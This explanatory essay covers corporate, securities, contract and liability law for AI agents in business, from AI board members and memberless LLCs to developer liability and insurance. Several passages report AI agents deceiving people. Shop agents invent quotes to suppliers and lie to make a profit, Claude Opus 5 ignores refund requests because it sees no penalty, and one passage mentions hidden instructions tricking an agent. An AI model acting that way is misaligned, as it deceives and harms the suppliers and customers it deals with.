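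An agent can still set prices, buy stock and recommend dismissals for a Delaware corporation, because directors have always hired others to do such work. But the directors keep a duty to oversee it. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no committee and no regular process for monitoring food safety. Directors who put an agent in charge of a company and arranged no reports on its conduct would run a similar risk. The standard is lenient, though. A shareholder has to show bad faith, such as making no attempt at oversight or knowingly ignoring warnings, so a board that read a monthly summary and missed a few invented quotes would probably not be liable.

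Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute describes these experts as persons, so it's unclear whether a director who relies directly on an AI agent's memo has the same protection. It would be safer for a human officer to check the memo and present it.

The United Kingdom is less strict about who sits on the board. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, "A company must have at least one director who is a natural person". The others may be any legal person, including another company, which still excludes an AI. If the only human director dies or resigns, the government can order the company to appoint a new one. Ignoring the order is an offence by the company and its responsible officers, according to Teacher Stern's *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?*

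British law is more explicit about how directors must make decisions. The Act provides that "A director of a company must exercise independent judgment". Directors can take advice if they decide for themselves whether to follow it, as the law firm RPC explains in *Oscars 2026* (2026). A director who carries out whatever an agent recommends, without considering it, would therefore normally breach this duty.

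The law makes an exception for conduct that the company's constitution authorises, so owners could perhaps write articles that let a director follow an agent. The director would still have a separate duty to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, a British bank, with more than £800 million of hidden losses. The High Court later disqualified three of the bank's former directors and held that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it.

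The rules on human directors and independent judgement had not changed by July 2026, but directors have had to verify their identity since November 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Parliament has also passed a section that would require every director to be human, with some exceptions. Gateley's *Directors disqualification and corporate directors* says the section is not in force, and Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023* says the planned restrictions have no start date.

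Some lawyers think such rules are already too strict. Stephen Bainbridge argued on a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2017) that requiring human directors prevents useful experiments with professional firms serving as a company's whole board. Such a firm could use agents for much of the work and, unlike an agent, would have its own money to pay damages.

### Two AI systems in the boardroom

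In February 2024 the Abu Dhabi investment company IHC appointed an AI, Aiden Insight, to its board as a "non-voting observer" (IHC, 2024). Aiden analyses data, assesses risks and monitors compliance. *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* (Middle East AI News, 2025) reports that a second version gave the board recommendations at its meeting on the company's results for the first quarter of 2025. Aiden has no formal power, and the directors remain responsible if they follow its advice.

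In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI called SKAI had become an independent board member with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI can vote on strategy, finance and governance (Marabai, *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, 2025). At its first meeting, which the prime minister chaired, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). Ordinary spreadsheet software could have produced these figures. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt, and the official account of the meeting describes no decision that depended on SKAI's vote. The fund still listed SKAI as a board member in August 2026.

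The appointment may also conflict with Kazakh law. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, quotes the statute on joint-stock companies: "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." The fund replied that under its special law, its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer, points out that this doesn't settle who is eligible to serve on it.

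Kazakh directors may not delegate their functions either. People have to give SKAI its documents, arrange for it to take part in meetings and perhaps sign its ballots when the board votes by post, and a court might treat this help as delegation. Ospanov therefore advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision in which SKAI took part. Such a case may never arise, because the shareholder with the right to sue is the government, which appointed SKAI. A director who had voted against the decision would probably have to bring it.

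### A company with no members

The Delaware rule on human directors applies to corporations. A limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible American form of business, doesn't need a board. In 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how someone could use an LLC to create a company that software runs alone:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner.
2. She signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular agent decides.
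3. She transfers money and the software to the company.
4. She resigns, and the agreement provides that the company continues without members.

The company, unlike the agent, is a legal person. It can own property, make contracts and go to court, and the agent's decisions count as the company's.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. A Delaware LLC without members normally dissolves unless somebody arranges for a new member within 90 days, although the agreement can change that period. Bayern also proposed a workaround in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

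Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, because they wouldn't fear punishment. They could trade under an ordinary company name without revealing that no human was in control. States also compete for company registrations, so a company could move if one state banned it. LoPucki added that American governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. That point became stronger in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a rule requiring them to report their owners.

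The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that courts would be unlikely to accept Bayern's reading of the statutes. The model LLC law that many states have adopted defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a judge could decide that the agreement lapses when the last member leaves. Bayern answered that LLC statutes are designed to leave such choices to whoever writes the agreement. No court seems to have settled the question. The version with two LLCs avoids the objection about missing members, but a judge might dismiss it as a sham.

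Bayern's 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations* also argues that companies without people are less frightening than they sound and could be useful. Criminals can already hide behind shell companies. Unless it used cryptocurrency, a company without members would still need a bank, which has to identify a person who controls the account. For now, a better reason not to worry is that agents are bad at business. All 15 companies in the Million-Bench test lost money, and a memberless company that did the same would eventually run out of it, though this protection will weaken as agents improve.

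### Investment advisers

An American investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) divided into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty in a 2019 interpretation. The duty of care requires advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's goals. The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser from putting its own interests first and requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. Both duties apply whether a person or an agent picks the shares. An adviser that delegates to an agent still needs good reason to believe the advice suits the client, and must tell the client if the agent favours funds that pay the adviser commission.

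The SEC already punishes firms for failing to control their models. In January 2025 the hedge fund manager Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. The firm's staff had found years earlier that employees could alter its trading models without approval, but the firm was slow to fix this. One employee's changes cost some clients $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. An adviser that let an agent rewrite its own strategy unchecked would have a similar weakness.

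Regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal that would have made firms eliminate certain conflicts of interest in predictive software. The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 include whether automated advice fits clients' circumstances and whether firms describe their AI accurately. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, warned in December 2025 about agents that act without human approval.

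Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no special rules for AI. It relies on firms' general duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers and on rules that make named senior managers responsible for each part of a firm. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised this approach as "wait and see" and asked for guidance by the end of the year on what those managers must do about AI. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, had said in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for its decisions whether people or AI tools make them. In March 2025 it warned the public that general AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice.

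These duties bind professional advisers. An investor who connects a general-purpose agent to her own brokerage account may have no fiduciary, even if the agent does what an adviser would do.

### Contracts and false statements

Nearly every American state has a law under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed it. An owner who gives her agent an email address, a company card and an instruction to buy supplies will therefore usually have to pay for what it orders, even if the business can't use it, such as eggs for a café without a stove.

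Limits that a user privately sets for an AI agent may not protect her. If an employer lets a manager appear to have authority, a contract the manager signs can bind the employer even when it exceeds a secret budget, and courts would probably treat an AI agent similarly. A buyer whose agent agreed to pay $900 for a phone on a $500 budget might well owe the $900. Her position would be better if the seller knew about the limit or had tricked the agent with hidden instructions.

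In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over trades made by computer programs. A fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, had left its market without normal prices, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. The court ruled that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Because a program cannot have knowledge in the legal sense, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known, and found no intention to exploit anyone's mistake.

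That test works for a program with fixed rules, but an agent running on a language model sets its own price, and its developer never thinks about the particular deal. A court might look at the owner's knowledge instead, but that would give her a reason to avoid learning what her agent does.

A company may also have to pay for an agent's false statements. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it follows the conventional reasoning that a company is responsible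 for what its website tells customers.

An agent's deliberate lies are harder to fit into the law. Fraud generally requires somebody to know that a statement is false, and an owner who never saw her agent's email citing an invented quote didn't know it was false. The supplier may still be able to cancel the contract, since English and American law often allow this even for innocent misstatements. If the owner later learns of the lie and lets the agent continue, she will find it difficult to claim that the next one was an innocent misstatement.

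### Should developers pay?

Several American proposals would let victims seek compensation from the developer. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Act would also create civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from one sponsor's office. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

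| Proposal | Who would pay, and when |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, if a lack of reasonable care causes harm; AI counts as a product |
| RISE Act (2025) | Developers get a conditional shield from lawsuits if they disclose how they train their models |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | AI firms owe a duty of care; federal law overrides state AI laws |
| CLAIM Act draft (October 2026) | Developers, with easier lawsuits for third parties whom their agents harm |
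| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

The details of the first four come from Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) and Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). None of the five was law in early December 2026.

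Economists usually want the person who can prevent harm most cheaply to be liable for it. Suppose 1,000 shops use the same model, and its false claims cost their suppliers £1 million a year. The developer could halve that loss by spending £200,000 on training. The shops could also halve it if each spent £1,000 on checks, or £1 million in total. On this view the developer should be liable, because the training would cost less than the £500,000 of harm it prevents, while the shops' checks would cost more.

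But owners can prevent some harm with little effort. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the most effective safeguard was one sentence, written by the user, forbidding a specific lie. If developers paid for all the harm, owners would have less reason to take such precautions. Their incentive therefore depends largely on what the SAFE AI Act would count as unintended. An owner who tells an agent to make a profit hasn't asked it to lie, but an owner who has read Andon Labs' results has some reason to expect that it will.

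Vague rules would also deter less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a policy blueprint for offering only a single principle on liability for severe harms, even though the other obligations depend on that liability to have consequences.

The European Union has gone further with physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a supplier who only lost money. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

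### Legal personhood

Some scholars would hold the AI itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

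The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made a newer case for limited rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that if AI systems could own property and make enforceable contracts, they would have something to lose from conflict with people and something to gain from trade. Their argument depends on the AI having goals that money helps it achieve. The benefit is less obvious for a shop agent instructed to make a profit for its owner.

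Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to escape their own liability. Air Canada tried something similar with its chatbot. Companies are also legal persons whose owners have limited liability, but they normally have directors a court can disqualify and managers it can jail. A supplier who can sue the shop would gain little from being able to sue its agent too, and would be much worse off if they could sue only the agent.

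### Bonds and insurance

A fine deters a business that cares only about money if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the law. Let *g* be the gain, *q* the chance of being caught, *F* the fine and *A* everything the business owns. Since it can't pay more than it has, the condition is

*q* × min(*F*, *A*) > *g*.

Suppose a company with no members can make £10,000 by cheating suppliers and has a one-in-four chance of being caught. To deter it, the fine must exceed £40,000. But if the company owns only £5,000, its expected loss is £1,250 however large the fine, so cheating is still profitable. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A human owner in the same position may still fear prison or disgrace, but an agent can't go to prison, and it has no reputation to lose if its operator can restart it under a new name.

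One remedy is to require the company to deposit a bond before it can trade. With a £50,000 bond, its expected loss from cheating would rise to £12,500, and cheating would no longer be profitable. The agent may not respond to this directly, though Claude Opus 5 did ignore refund requests partly because it saw no clear penalty. The bond mainly affects whoever puts up the money, who then has a reason to watch the agent. Delaware already allows corporations to secure the honesty of their officers and agents "by bond or otherwise", but such a bond protects the company. A bond to protect suppliers and customers would have to pay them directly. Requiring one would also burden honest small businesses.

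Compulsory insurance would need less cash. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing £500,000 of harm, so an insurer has to charge at least £10,000 a year to cover it. If a safer agent has a 0.5% chance and its cover costs £2,500, the owner has a reason to switch even if she doesn't care about the victims. This works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart, because if it charges £6,000 for either one, she saves nothing on insurance by choosing the safer agent.

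Insurers have little experience for setting such prices because models change every few months, and one faulty update could produce claims from thousands of shops at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies. But at least one startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents and sells insurance for them. Most policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so an agent's invented quotes may not be covered unless the policy specifically includes them.
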